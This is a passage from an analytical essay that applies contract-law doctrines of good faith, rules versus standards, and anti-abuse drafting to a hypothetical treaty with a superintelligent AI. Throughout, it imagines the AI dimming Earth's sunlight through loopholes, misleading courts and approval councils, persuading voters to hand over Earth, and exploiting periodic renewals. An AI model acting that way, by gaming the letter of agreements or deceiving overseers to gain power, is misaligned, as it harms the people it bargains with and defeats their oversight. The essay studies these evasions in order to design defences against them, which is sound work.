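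American courts read a duty of good faith into most contracts, even if the parties didn't write one. In 1933, New York's highest court ruled on a contract that gave one party half the receipts from the revival of a play and a veto over any arrangements except those for the film rights. Films were silent when the parties signed. Once films had sound, the other party sold the film rights without asking. The wording seemed to allow the sale, but the court ruled it a breach because neither party to a contract may destroy the other's right to benefit from it. MacMahon (2015), in *Good Faith and Fair Dealing as an Underenforced Legal Norm*, thinks this was the first time an American state adopted good faith as a general doctrine.

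In 1955, the same court endorsed the principle again but ruled the other way. A women's clothing store on Fifth Avenue rented the lower floors of a building for 4 percent of everything it sold there, and later rented part of the fifth floor for a fixed sum. It then moved its furs, its most expensive goods, to the fifth floor, and the landlord lost its share of those sales. The court ruled for the store based on the wording of the first lease. Gordley (2021), in *Peter Gerhart on Good Faith*, argues that the court should have asked why the store moved the furs, because moving them to cut the rent would be bad faith, while moving them to sell more would be fine.

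Scholars disagree about whether anyone can define the term. Robert Summers argued in 1968 that "good faith" has no general meaning of its own. Summers called it an excluder, a term that works by ruling things out, as the philosopher J. L. Austin thought "real" did. If you call something real, you may mean that it isn't a dream, or that it isn't a fake, depending on the context. MacMahon gives Summers's list of what good faith rules out when people perform a contract:

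- evading the spirit of the deal
- slacking off
- deliberately doing only most of what the contract requires
- abusing a power to specify terms
- abusing a power to decide whether the other side has complied
- obstructing the other side, or failing to cooperate with it

Summers didn't think the list was complete. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, adopted this approach in 1981, with a comment that a complete catalogue is impossible. Robert Braucher, who drafted the section, told colleagues that it "needs specification the worst way, and specification is not to be had".

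Gordley objects that nobody can exclude bad faith without already knowing what it is. Summers (2009), in *Good Faith Revisited*, answers that judges give reasons when they rule something out, and that these reasons guide later cases. If a worker agrees to accept whatever pay the employer judges reasonable, and the employer then refuses to name a figure, that is plainly bad faith, and it is easy to work out what good faith would have required. Summers sees little conflict among the many court decisions, whereas Feinman, in *Good Faith and Reasonable Expectations*, finds many of the opinions confused. Even if Summers is right, the method needs a long series of cases, and the reserve agreement might produce only one serious dispute.

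In 1980, Steven Burton proposed a definition of bad faith that doesn't need a list. Anyone who signs a contract gives up some opportunities, and a party acts in bad faith when it uses its discretion under the contract to take them back. A critic replied that every breach takes back an opportunity, as when someone promises to mow a neighbour's lawn for 10 dollars and goes fishing instead. Gordley answers that Burton's test is for cases that the contract's wording doesn't settle, and that the lawn case doesn't need it because anyone can see whether the lawn was mowed.

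Burton's test fits part of the sunlight case well. By signing the reserve agreement, the AI gave up the chance to rule Earth. If it dims the light to gain a veto over who holds office, it is using its discretion over the collectors to get that chance back. But if it dims the light only because it wants the energy, the test gives no clear answer, because the humans and the AI would still disagree about whether it gave up that energy when it signed.

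### Taking advantage of an oversight

*Market Street Associates Limited Partnership v. Frey* (Posner, 1991), an American case about a shopping centre in Milwaukee, comes closer to the reserve agreement. Judge Richard Posner had to decide whether a tenant could profit from something its landlord had overlooked.

In 1968, the retailer J.C. Penney sold some properties to General Electric's pension trust and leased them back for 25 years. Under paragraph 34 of the lease, the tenant could ask the trust to finance improvements. If the negotiations failed, the tenant could buy the property for roughly the original price plus 6 percent a year. Twenty years later, a partnership called Market Street Associates was the tenant of one of the properties, a shopping centre. It wanted to buy the centre, but the trust asked for $3 million. Market Street then asked the trust for $2 million in financing, without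 mentioning paragraph 34. The trust refused because it wasn't interested in loans below $7 million, and Market Street claimed the right to buy the centre for about $1 million.

Posner held parties to a stricter standard after signing a contract than before. Before signing, both sides are wary, and a party may keep quiet about what it knows. It may even buy something it knows the seller undervalues, because otherwise it would have no reason to spend money finding out what things are worth. After signing, people lower their guard, and a party may not deliberately take advantage of the other when the other overlooks its own rights under the contract. Posner compared doing so to theft, which produces nothing of value and makes people spend money on locks.

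This helps the humans less than they might hope, because they overlooked the sunlight before they signed, when the AI was still free to keep quiet. Posner also quotes an earlier opinion that forbids taking advantage "in a way that could not have been contemplated at the time of drafting". But the AI did contemplate dimming the Sun during drafting, and the humans could have.

Posner's broader account of good faith is more useful to them. It treats the duty as a guess at the terms the parties would have negotiated if they had foreseen the dispute. Suppose a bakery may buy all the gas it needs at a fixed price, and the market price doubles. Courts won't let the bakery order extra gas to resell, even if the contract doesn't forbid it, because the parties would have forbidden it if they had thought of it.

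The result in Market Street's case depended on what its general partner, William Orenstein, had believed. Not mentioning paragraph 34 was honest if he thought the trust knew about it or would look it up, but a trick if he hoped nobody there would notice. Posner sent the case back for a trial, partly so that the judge could see the witnesses and decide whom to believe. The judge ruled for the trust, and Posner's appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, upheld the ruling in 1994. A judge who watched a superintelligence testify would probably learn very little about what it had believed.

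Posner justifies the duty of good faith by the money it saves on precautions, but Gordley thinks this is the wrong reason. Some tricks are so unexpected that nobody would have paid for precautions against them. Forbidding these tricks saves no money, but they are still unfair. Many of a superintelligence's tricks would be of this kind, so a judge who cared only about saving money on precautions might see little point in forbidding them.

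Many courts enforce the duty of good faith narrowly. When Burger King allowed a competing restaurant to open near a franchisee's two restaurants in Montana, a court rejected the franchisee's claim because Burger King hadn't broken any express term. Feinman objects that this makes the duty superfluous. Under such a rule, a party that complied with the literal terms of a contract could never breach the duty.

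MacMahon partly defends the courts' caution, arguing that the duty of good faith binds people even where no court will enforce it, and that those who ignore it may lose business or their reputation. But an AI that feared only provable breaches would have no reason to respect the part of the duty that the interpreter didn't enforce.

### Tax laws against following only the letter

Tax law offers some of the best evidence on whether a general clause can stop literal compliance, because tax authorities deal with clever people whose job is to look for loopholes.

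In 1928, an American named Evelyn Gregory created a company, passed some shares through it to reduce the tax on them, and dissolved it within a week. The steps matched the tax code's definition of a corporate reorganisation, but in 1935 the Supreme Court refused to treat them as one because they had no business purpose.

Congress wrote a version of this idea into the tax code in 2010, as the economic substance doctrine. A transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose besides saving that tax. Otherwise, the taxpayer loses the tax benefit and pays a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent for hiding the relevant facts. In 2023, a federal trial court used the doctrine against Liberty Global, a telecommunications company that had exploited a gap in a new tax law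 to shelter a gain of about 2.4 billion dollars. But the test applies only where the doctrine is "relevant", and Congress left the courts to decide when it is.

Britain's General Anti-Abuse Rule dates from 2013. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it lets the tax authority, HMRC, act against schemes that follow the letter of the law but not Parliament's intent. It covers arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, so a judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must still ask whether a reasonable person could disagree. Hatjantonas (2012) traces this "double reasonableness test" to a 2011 report by the barrister Graham Aaronson. HMRC must also get an opinion from an independent panel before making a final decision to apply the rule.

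The panel's first opinion, in 2017, went against a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion, so the rule can reach at least some artificial schemes. But its range is narrow. An article on the legal news site Mondaq describes the rule as a powerful measure that HMRC should use only against "egregious" tax planning. Phillips and Stewart (2013) warned that taxpayers whose affairs didn't match the official examples still wouldn't know whether the rule applied to them, and Tax Adviser later suggested that panel opinions on a broader range of cases would help. It is hard to tell how much the rule deters, because nobody can count the schemes that people abandoned for fear of it.

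In the reserve agreement, a double reasonableness test would give the AI more to gain by keeping its word, because an interpreter who condemned only what nobody could reasonably defend would rarely punish an AI that had kept it. Depriving Earth of light to win control of its governments would surely fail the test. But dimming the light by a tenth of a percent might pass, and so might dismantling the computers in orbit, if some reasonable people didn't regard software copies as human.

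### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour, an example from Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000), is a rule because only the driver's speed matters. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) explains the difference as one of timing, with lawmakers settling the content of a rule before anyone acts and a court settling the content of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply.

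Good faith is a standard, which suits drafters who can't foresee what they need to forbid. But the humans might not find out what it required until after a disaster, such as failed harvests.

Vague standards do constrain people. Drivers slow down in fog without a sign that tells them by how much, and someone who can't tell where a court will draw the line has a reason to stay well away from it. Suppose the AI could take up to 10 percent of Earth's sunlight, gains 10 for each percent it takes, and loses 100 if a court finds a breach. If a rule allows it to take 5 percent, it takes exactly 5. Now replace the rule with a ban on taking an "unreasonable" amount. The court's limit could be anywhere up to 5 percent, and the chance that $x$ percent exceeds it is $0.04x^2$. The AI expects to gain

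$$10x - 100 \times 0.04x^2 = 10x - 4x^2,$$

which is highest when $x$ is 1.25. The vague standard holds the AI to a quarter of what the rule allowed.

This depends on the AI being unsure what the court will do. If the AI could predict the court's limit exactly, it would take everything up to that limit, which averages about 3.3 percent. The standard would then work as a rule again, but one the humans didn't know. A superintelligence could probably predict most judges much better than a human lawyer can, so vagueness would restrain it less than it restrains people.

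### Four clauses for the reserve agreement

The humans could try to write good faith into the reserve agreement in at least four ways:

1. *A list of bad-faith acts.* "Neither party shall hide a danger from the other, obstruct the other's use of its rights, or use its own rights to extract concessions."
2. *A statement of purpose.* "Neither party shall defeat the purpose of this agreement, which is that humanity keeps and governs a habitable home."
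3. *An imaginary negotiation.* "In a case that they did not both foresee, the parties shall do what they would have agreed had they foreseen it."
4. *Informed acceptance.* "Neither party shall do anything that the other would refuse to accept if fully informed."

The list covers the AI's offer to sell back the warmth in exchange for vetoes. But the AI could dim the light, demand nothing, and accept the best offer that desperate governments would soon bring it. The drafters could cover this by adding evasion of the spirit of the deal, the first item on Summers's list. But a judge who could apply that item reliably would hardly need the other items.

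The statement of purpose is stronger than a preamble because it forbids conduct as well as guiding how people read the other terms. It would protect the sunlight even if the meaning of "all energy" were clear. But the AI could use it against the humans, who sometimes make their planet less habitable. If they kept warming it, the AI could accuse them of breaching the clause and present dimming the Sun as the remedy. If they started a nuclear arms race, it could ask to enter the atmosphere to stop them.

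Posner's imaginary negotiation works well for the sunlight if the court knows how much each side values it. The light is worth a great deal to the humans and very little to an AI that has the rest of the Sun's output, so if both had thought of it, they would surely have left it with the humans. But the AI could mislead the court. Suppose the light is worth 100 to the humans and 1 to the AI. If the AI persuades the court that the light is worth 150 to it, the court will conclude that the parties would have left the light with the AI. It is also unclear how much foresight the court should imagine the parties having. Parties who had foreseen everything would have known who would win a war, and the AI might then have offered the humans much less.

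Gordley points out a deeper problem with Posner's idea. Sometimes the parties couldn't have written a suitable term even if drafting had cost nothing, because nobody can list every way to misuse a discretion or deprive the other side of the benefit of the agreement. At most, they could have agreed to act in good faith, which is the duty the term was supposed to explain.

The informed acceptance clause turns the AI's greater knowledge to the humans' advantage. If people would refuse the dimming once they understood it, the AI mustn't do it, however gradually. But read literally, the clause lets each side veto anything the other does. Fully informed humans might refuse to let the AI mine Jupiter simply because they could charge for permission. The drafters could require refusals to be reasonable, but then someone would have to judge what was reasonable.

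That clause is also hard to apply to the vote to hand over Earth. The voters accept, and after eighty years of listening to the AI, they may be very well informed. They might have refused if they had learned the same facts from someone else or in a different order, but perhaps only the AI could work out whether they would have.

### The dilemma

The trouble with these clauses is an instance of a general argument:

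1. The point of a good-faith clause is to forbid conduct that keeps the letter of an agreement but defeats its purpose.
2. Either the wording of the clause settles which conduct this is in every case, or it leaves some cases to someone's judgement.
3. To settle every case, the drafters would have to foresee every way of defeating the purpose. They can't, so a clause that tries to spell everything out will have gaps.
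4. If the clause leaves cases to judgement, either an interpreter or the AI itself must do the judging.
5. An interpreter can be mistaken or biased, and the AI will judge fairly only if its motives lead it to.
6. So where the wording runs out, the clause is only as good as the interpreter or the AI's motives.

The argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that good-faith clauses are useless. The gaps may be small and the interpreter may be good. Drafters can also combine the two approaches, as Britain did when it added official guidance and a panel to a general test. The same argument applies to contracts between people, which mostly work because judges are tolerably fair and most people don't want to cheat. People could rely less on either safeguard with a superintelligence, which would search for the gaps, influence the interpreter if it could, and perhaps not mind cheating.

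The philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart (not the economist Oliver Hart) gave a well-known defence of the third premise. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but may or may not cover roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty about what general words cover *open texture*. Rule-makers can't eliminate it, he argued, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. For example, nobody has had to weigh a child's fun against other people's quiet until somebody brings a toy car to the park.

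Hart's second reason is a particular problem for the reserve agreement. If the signers never considered whether software copies of people are human, they may have had no view for even a perfect mind-reader to discover.

Lon Fuller replied to Hart in 1958 that purpose matters even where a word seems clear. Suppose some veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the ban on vehicles in the park covers it. Gordley retells another of Fuller's examples, adapted from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which parents ask a babysitter to teach their children a game and the babysitter teaches them to duel with kitchen knives. The parents never thought of excluding knife fights, but anyone who knows why they wanted a game can tell that they didn't mean one like that.

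Fuller's view helps the humans argue their case. If nobody can tell what a term covers without asking what it is for, the AI can't appeal to the word "all" alone. But the view also makes more cases depend on somebody's judgement.

The humans might try to control that judgement with another rule, such as "Read every term in the light of its purpose." But the AI could misread that rule too. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2, correctly writes the series up to 1,000, and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil insists that this is going on in the same way, and could also misunderstand any further explanation. In 1982 Saul Kripke made the puzzle more precise with an operation called "quus", which gives the same answer as "plus" if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only added smaller numbers can't prove from their past answers that they meant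 plus. Similarly, the AI could claim that "good faith" had always permitted dimming the Sun once the collectors were finished, and no earlier case would contradict it.

If this regress of interpretations showed that no clause can bind anyone, it would also show that no one can follow the rule for addition, yet people do add. Wittgenstein thought that following a rule is ultimately a practice people learn through training, not a matter of finding the right interpretation. In Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, a community counts someone as adding if their answers agree with everyone else's. On either view, people stop the regress by agreeing on how to apply the rule, not by writing a better one. A tribunal whose members agreed on how to apply "good faith" could reject the AI's reading of it, even if they couldn't prove that reading wrong.

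### An AI that understands the purpose

One reply to the dilemma is that a superintelligence would understand the agreement's purpose better than the people who wrote it. Even the models that handed over a single pencil usually knew that the user wanted more. So perhaps the humans could just write "Do what we meant."

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) shows how much such an instruction requires of whoever receives it. In its example, a machine can bring about any outcome you describe but doesn't know what you value. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask the machine to get her far away from it. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. You could add that she must be alive, and then that she must be unhurt, but there would always be another condition to add. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if the machine already judges outcomes by your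 standards, in which case you can just wish for whatever you should wish for.

The machine in that story understands nothing, so the story alone doesn't answer the reply. Rob Bensinger's *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) does answer it. It argues that a superintelligence could work out what people meant, but its makers would have to give it the goal of acting on this before it was clever enough to understand them. Otherwise, by the time it understood, it would already want something else.

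The AI in the reserve agreement already wants something else, but its understanding could still help the humans if it expected the interpreter to punish conduct that defeated the agreement's purpose. It would then use everything it knew about people to predict what the interpreter would condemn, and avoid it. This might protect people better than any list if the interpreter were good, but the AI would follow a bad interpreter's mistakes just as carefully.

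OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models already set some firm limits and ask the models to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Relying on judgement makes sense when a company can also train the model to care about the document's purpose. People would need the reserve agreement only if that training had failed.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue instead that the missing terms needn't be in the contract. In their vase example, the human mover walks round the vase because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling ashamed. Movers don't need a list of fragile things, because they can work out what other people would condemn. What people would condemn depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured patients, people might not care about the vase, unless it is sacred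 and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want designers to build AI that can predict whether people would condemn an action and that treats such condemnation as a reason not to act. They think outside penalties, such as damages or lost work, would be difficult to apply to AI. They see more promise in a built-in penalty, analogous to guilt and shame, for actions that people would judge wrong.

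This approach is promising for an AI that people are still designing, but the reserve agreement is with an AI that they can no longer redesign. A superintelligence could predict human disapproval very accurately without caring about it. The box mover's contract also works because both parties belong to a society with courts and customs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield contrast this with two people who have always lived alone on a desert island. Humans and a superintelligence might begin rather like the islanders, with few shared customs.

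Human norms could still make the penalties more credible. People in most societies would think it monstrous to starve a planet for political power, so their governments could agree to punish the AI for it without first settling what "energy beyond Earth" means. They would find it much harder to agree about dismantling the computers in orbit, because no society has had to decide how to treat a billion people who live as software.

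## Ways of drafting that need less foresight

The drafters could also write the reserve agreement so that forgetting something does less harm. Six devices might help, and people already use versions of most of them.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* uses several ways of drafting that need less foresight. MIRI wrote it for states that want to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and it appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A later version is part of Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. No AI is a party to this treaty, but MIRI had a similar problem in drafting it, because the technology it restricts changes very quickly and some of the people it restricts would look for ways around the wording.

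### A list of permitted actions

The reserve agreement lets the AI use everything beyond Earth, apart from a few bans. The drafters could reverse this:

> Beyond Earth, the AI may do only what Annex A lists.

Annex A might let the AI mine named asteroids, collect sunlight in mapped zones, and build computers from what it mines. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on the nearest unblocked strategy suggests a similar approach to designing AI systems, in which an AI is kept within categories of plans that people have actively approved, instead of being allowed everything outside a list of bans.

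The difference between a list of bans and a list of permissions grows as the AI becomes more capable. A list of bans lets the AI carry out each new plan it thinks of until somebody forbids it, while a list of permissions makes it wait until somebody allows the plan, unless the plan is a new way of doing something already listed. Mistakes are also easier to correct with a list of permissions, because the AI loses from a forgotten permission and will point it out, whereas it has no reason to tell the humans about a forgotten ban that harms them.

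Inspection becomes easier too. Scher and colleagues would allow medium-sized training runs to use only approved methods, and inspectors would treat any new method as evidence of forbidden research, without having to understand it. Likewise, under the reserve agreement, an unfamiliar machine near Mars would be a breach even if no human could work out what it was for.

A list of permitted actions stops the AI from raising emigrants who share its aims, or dismantling the computers on which a billion people live, because neither is listed. But the entries are written in ordinary words, which leave the usual gaps. Permission to "collect sunlight", without a map, would bring back the original loophole, and permission to trade with people would allow eighty years of persuasion. Even a narrow entry can have effects that its drafters missed. For example, mining a named asteroid might nudge it towards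 Earth.

A list of what is permitted rules out everything useful that nobody thought to include. The AI would also give up most of what the original agreement offered it, so it would want more in return.

### Floors on measured outcomes

A floor sets a minimum for something that people can measure:

> The AI shall ensure that the sunlight reaching the top of Earth's atmosphere is at least 1,360 watts per square metre.

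The drafters can write this without foreseeing collectors, because it covers every way of dimming the light. Nobody has to prove what the AI knew or intended. Lawyers call this strict liability. European law, for example, makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took every possible care.

This particular floor is badly drafted, though. Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages about 1,361 watts per square metre, but ranges from about 1,408 in early January to 1,317 in early July because Earth's distance from the Sun varies. The AI would breach the clause every July unless it added light. The clause also counts all wavelengths alike, so the AI could take the visible light that plants need and replace it with the same number of watts of infrared.

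A better clause would refer to the past:

> At every place, season and wavelength, sunlight shall stay within the range that people recorded before this agreement.

This rules out too much light as well as too little. The AI could hold the light at the bottom of the range forever, but the Sun's total output normally varies by only about a tenth of a percent. The satellites that measure the light would need protection, because the original agreement lets the AI use matter beyond Earth.

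A floor can still take effect too late. Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, makes this criticism of proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. A ban defined by that outcome can't be applied until the outcome has happened, when no one will be left to enforce it. Hernandez prefers to ban measurable steps towards the disaster, as nuclear agreements do with thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

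The sunlight floor has a milder form of this problem, since by the time the light falls, the AI has already built its collectors. The drafters could therefore add a rule about an earlier step:

> The AI shall place nothing on any straight line between the Sun and Earth.

People could detect a breach of the rule about straight lines while the AI was still building. But the agreement gives the AI all matter beyond Earth, including the Sun, and over a very long time the AI might remove enough of the Sun's matter to dim it. That would violate the floor on sunlight without breaking this rule.

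The If Anyone Builds It draft uses both kinds of term. It defines superintelligence by outcome, as an AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. It also bans activities that "materially advance" towards one, and it attaches numerical limits to that phrase. States may not allow training runs of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, and runs above $10^{22}$ need approval. Unauthorised work that exceeds the limits counts as an attempt to build a superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. The draft also forbids states from splitting up or moving groups of chips to get below a threshold.

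Numerical limits on computing go out of date as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in five years a training run at the limit could achieve what would take 243 times as much computing today. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and lets an international agency change the limits.

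People also optimize for whatever number a law uses. Hernandez compares this to multinational companies that avoid tax legally, and guesses that they still manage to do perhaps 80 percent of what the law was meant to prevent. There is no good numerical measure of human self-government. As with Carroll's theorem, the protection covers only what people can measure.

Otherwise, this device is cheap, because the AI would hardly miss the sunlight.

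### Disclosure and consent

The humans could make the AI ask before it did anything doubtful:

> Before carrying out a plan that this agreement does not clearly permit, the AI shall describe the plan and its likely effects to a council of human governments and obtain the council's consent. If the council does not respond, consent is refused.

The council then only has to judge plans, which is usually easier than thinking of them. The clause would catch honest misunderstandings, such as the one about the station at 300 kilometres, before they did harm. It would also stop an AI that honestly followed it from slowly dimming the light or dismantling the orbiting computers.

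The rule about silence matters because an AI could submit plans far faster than a council could read them. In the draft treaty, a training run normally counts as approved if the agency hasn't replied within 30 days, though the agency may extend the deadline.

However, the AI decides which plans to disclose, and it would say that the agreement clearly permits it to use "all energy". It could also describe a plan truthfully and still mislead the council about what matters. Arbital accepts that checking new plans with people might prevent disaster if the AI never deceived them, but warns against relying on this. *Treaty-Following AI* cites research in which training on human approval made models better at convincing people they were right, but no better at the task.

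A council that rarely makes mistakes could still eventually approve a harmful plan. Suppose it approves one harmful plan in a hundred. If the AI submits a hundred harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent. If the agreement allows only ten, the chance is about 10 percent. The drafters could limit the number of plans the AI may submit, or charge it for each one the council refuses.

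They could also make persuasion harder. Members of the council could serve briefly, see only short written answers, and have no other contact with the AI. Consent could lapse after five years, so that people could withdraw it after seeing the results. The draft treaty similarly lets the agency order a pause in an approved training run if the model shows worrying behaviour.

These methods don't help much with a vote to hand over Earth, because people couldn't reverse the handover. In ordinary cases, they cause delays, and the AI might refuse to reveal plans that humans could use against it.

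### Very long texts

*Treaty-Following AI* points out that AI agents can read far longer treaties than diplomats can. States could therefore write rules for individual military bases or undersea cables, and rules that apply only if someone invents a certain technology. They could also search a draft for loopholes and add responses before signing. The reserve agreement might say:

> Annexes 1 to 10,000 govern the situations they describe. If two annexes conflict, the one that restricts the AI more prevails.

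The last sentence uses O'Keefe's rule about ambiguity. One annex could define any future software copies of human brains as human beings. Other annexes could cover mirrors, infrared light and the removal of matter from the Sun.

Other AI systems could find many loopholes that human lawyers would miss, and comparing their results would give some idea of how many remain, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one system finds 60 loopholes and another finds 50, including 30 that the first also found. The second system found half of the loopholes on the first system's list, so it probably found about half of all the loopholes, which suggests a total of about 100. Together the two found 80, so about 20 are left.

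The estimate assumes that the systems search independently and that every loophole is equally easy to find. A loophole that only a superintelligence could find would appear on neither list and wouldn't affect the estimate, so the agreement could contain many such loopholes even if the two lists matched perfectly.

*Treaty-Following AI* also warns that a longer text can introduce new ambiguities and contradictions, some of which a party might plant deliberately. A text of 100 clauses has 4,950 pairs that could conflict, while one of 10,000 has about 50 million. If one pair in a million conflicts, the longer text contains about 50 contradictions. The rule about conflicts would settle those that somebody noticed, as long as the interpreter agreed that the clauses conflicted and could tell which one restricted the AI more.

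Human governments would also struggle to negotiate a text that no person could read in full. They would have to trust AI systems to tell them what they were signing.

### Expiry, review and amendment

An agreement with an end date limits how long a mistake can last:

> This agreement lasts thirty years. The parties shall review it every five years and may amend it by mutual consent.

If the agreement were reviewed every five years, the drafters wouldn't have to decide now how to treat kinds of people who don't exist yet. The reviews would also make people compare current sunlight with the original level, so they would be less likely to miss gradual dimming. But a review doesn't help if the AI can exploit a loophole within five years or refuses to give it up.

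The main danger is that the AI will probably be stronger at each renewal. Suppose the two sides divide 100 units, and each gets what it would have after a conflict plus half of the remainder. When they sign, a conflict would leave the humans with 20 and the AI with 40, so the humans get 40. Thirty years later, a conflict would leave the humans with nothing and the AI with 90, so the humans get only 5. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a similar worry among states that lag behind in AI. A leading state might promise them a share of the benefits, then break that promise once its lead was large enough.

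The draft treaty has no end date, so it does not need regular renewal. States review it every three years, but any single state can block a change to the main text. The head of the agency can change technical limits immediately for 30 days, after which a majority of a 15-member council must approve them. States can therefore update the limits quickly without changing the treaty's purposes. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions when certain conditions held, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years. The reserve agreement could similarly make the sunlight floor permanent and review only the list of permitted actions.

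A review can also do harm by reopening questions that the contract had settled. In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), Hart and Moore argue that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. They distinguish performance within the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which it can't. They assume that keeping to the spirit is almost no burden, so a party that feels well treated will do it. A party that gets less than it feels entitled to will *shade*, or hold back some of this cooperation. For example, a caterer who feels underpaid may skimp on the ingredients for a wedding cake.

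Suppose the catering is worth 100 to the client and costs the caterer nothing. If they leave the price open until the week of the wedding, each feels entitled to the full 100. At a price of $p$, the client feels deprived of $p$ and the caterer of $100-p$, so their grievances total 100 whatever the price. If each unit of grievance causes $\theta$ units of damage through shading, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, they lose $100\theta$. If they fix the price six months earlier, while several caterers are competing for the job, they have nothing left to argue about.

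A fixed price can prevent a worthwhile deal. If a client and a caterer fix the price at 9 and the caterer's costs turn out to be 10, the caterer won't work, even if the client would gladly have paid 20. A contract that allows any price from 9 to 10 would save the deal, but when costs are low, the two will argue over which price in that range to use. Hart and Moore therefore expect contracts to allow limited flexibility. They also think the parties should build it into the original contract, because changing a price later can make people feel entitled to other changes.

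Experiments with people support the main idea. Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011) found considerable shading under flexible contracts and much less under rigid ones (*Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence*).

AI agents may not treat contracts this way. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested LLM agents in a game where a seller can spend 8 to adapt a product, which raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. The buyer has an option to buy it for 15. In the strict version, a buyer who declines the option can't buy at all, but in the renegotiable version the buyer can then offer a lower price. Like the power plant's owner with the boiler, a selfish seller who foresees this hold-up won't spend the 8.

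In an earlier experiment with people, sellers adapted the product in 67.2 percent of pairs under the renegotiable option, compared with 41.5 percent without a contract. The experimenters thought the agreed price had acted as a reference point. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played, no seller adapted the product in 288 games with the renegotiable option, but every seller did in 288 games with the strict one. Yao and colleagues then removed the instruction to maximise profit, and the sellers made the same choices.

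Each game was a single exchange, so the agents had no reputation to protect. Even so, the result gives reason not to assume that the original terms would restrain an AI in a later review. The strict option worked because the game's rules made renegotiation impossible, which no treaty can do.

Hart and Moore's assumptions also fit the reserve agreement poorly. Humans bargaining with a single superintelligence have no competitive market by which to judge what terms are fair. And keeping to the spirit of the agreement might require the AI to give up a great deal, such as the chance to govern Earth, so treating it well might not be enough to get it to do so.

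### Human control of everything unlisted

The humans could claim the residual control rights:

> Humanity shall decide every matter that this agreement does not expressly settle. The AI shall not act on any such matter until humanity has decided it.

This goes further than the consent clause, because humans could also make rules about things the AI had never proposed. For instance, they could protect the people in the orbiting computers.

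The AI could still make its usual argument about "all energy". The clause also creates a new target, the council that would have to speak for humanity, because whoever controlled it would control everything the drafters had forgotten.

People could forgo a lot of value. Suppose 1,000 unlisted plans come up each year. Of these, 999 would each bring the two sides a joint gain of 10, and one would harm humans. The council always recognises the harmful plan, but it has time to study only 100 plans a year. If the AI carries out every plan, the total gain is 9,990 minus the harm. If the council decides, the total is at most 1,000. Human control is worthwhile only if the harmful plan does at least about 9,000 of damage, or 900 times the benefit of an ordinary plan. Losing Earth's climate or self-government could easily be that bad, but most mistakes wouldn't be.

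The draft treaty has a similar drawback. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it means forgoing beneficial AI capabilities, although the council can make exceptions by a two-thirds vote for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Humans could also misuse this power by charging the AI for permission. The AI might then avoid investments that humans could exploit, just as the farmer who depends on the AI for sunlight might. To prevent this, the drafters could let humans refuse a plan but not sell their approval. That would also stop the AI from buying consent, but it would rule out good bargains, such as permission for a new mine in exchange for a cure for a disease.

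Hart and Moore's model gives some support for letting humans decide. In the model, a party that feels shortchanged may shade, which means cutting back on its performance in retaliation. If one side never shades, this problem disappears when the other side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An AI without any sense of grievance wouldn't retaliate against humans for making the final decision, but it would still look for loopholes that served its aims.

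### Combining the devices

The list of permissions, the duty to disclose and human control of everything unlisted work best together. The AI can do the routine work on the list without asking, but it must tell the council what else it wants to do, and humans then decide what happens next. Without the list, the AI could keep claiming that the phrase "all energy" had already settled the matter.

Floors provide a separate check. If sunlight falls below its floor, something has gone wrong, even if the council approved the plan or the list allowed it. The floors should therefore override every other term, and no review should be able to lower them. Long annexes are most useful for technical details such as maps and measurements. Expiry is the hardest device to combine with the other devices, because the AI could make removing the others a condition of renewal.

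Floors depend least on an honest interpreter, though someone trustworthy has to read the instruments. The other devices depend on how words such as "clearly" and "expressly" are interpreted, or on what a listed activity is taken to include. A clause stating the agreement's purpose could guide that interpretation, but it would need an honest interpreter too. Making humans the final judges would bring back the problem of the biased court.

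| Device | Evasions it stops | Evasions it leaves open | Main cost | Need for an honest interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | New kinds of plan, such as raising loyal emigrants | Harmful ways of doing listed things | Useful actions that nobody listed | High for broad entries, lower for named places and objects |
| Floors on measured outcomes | Any method of dimming the light | Harm to anything unmeasured, including self-government | Independent instruments and regular updates | Low, if the instruments are trustworthy |
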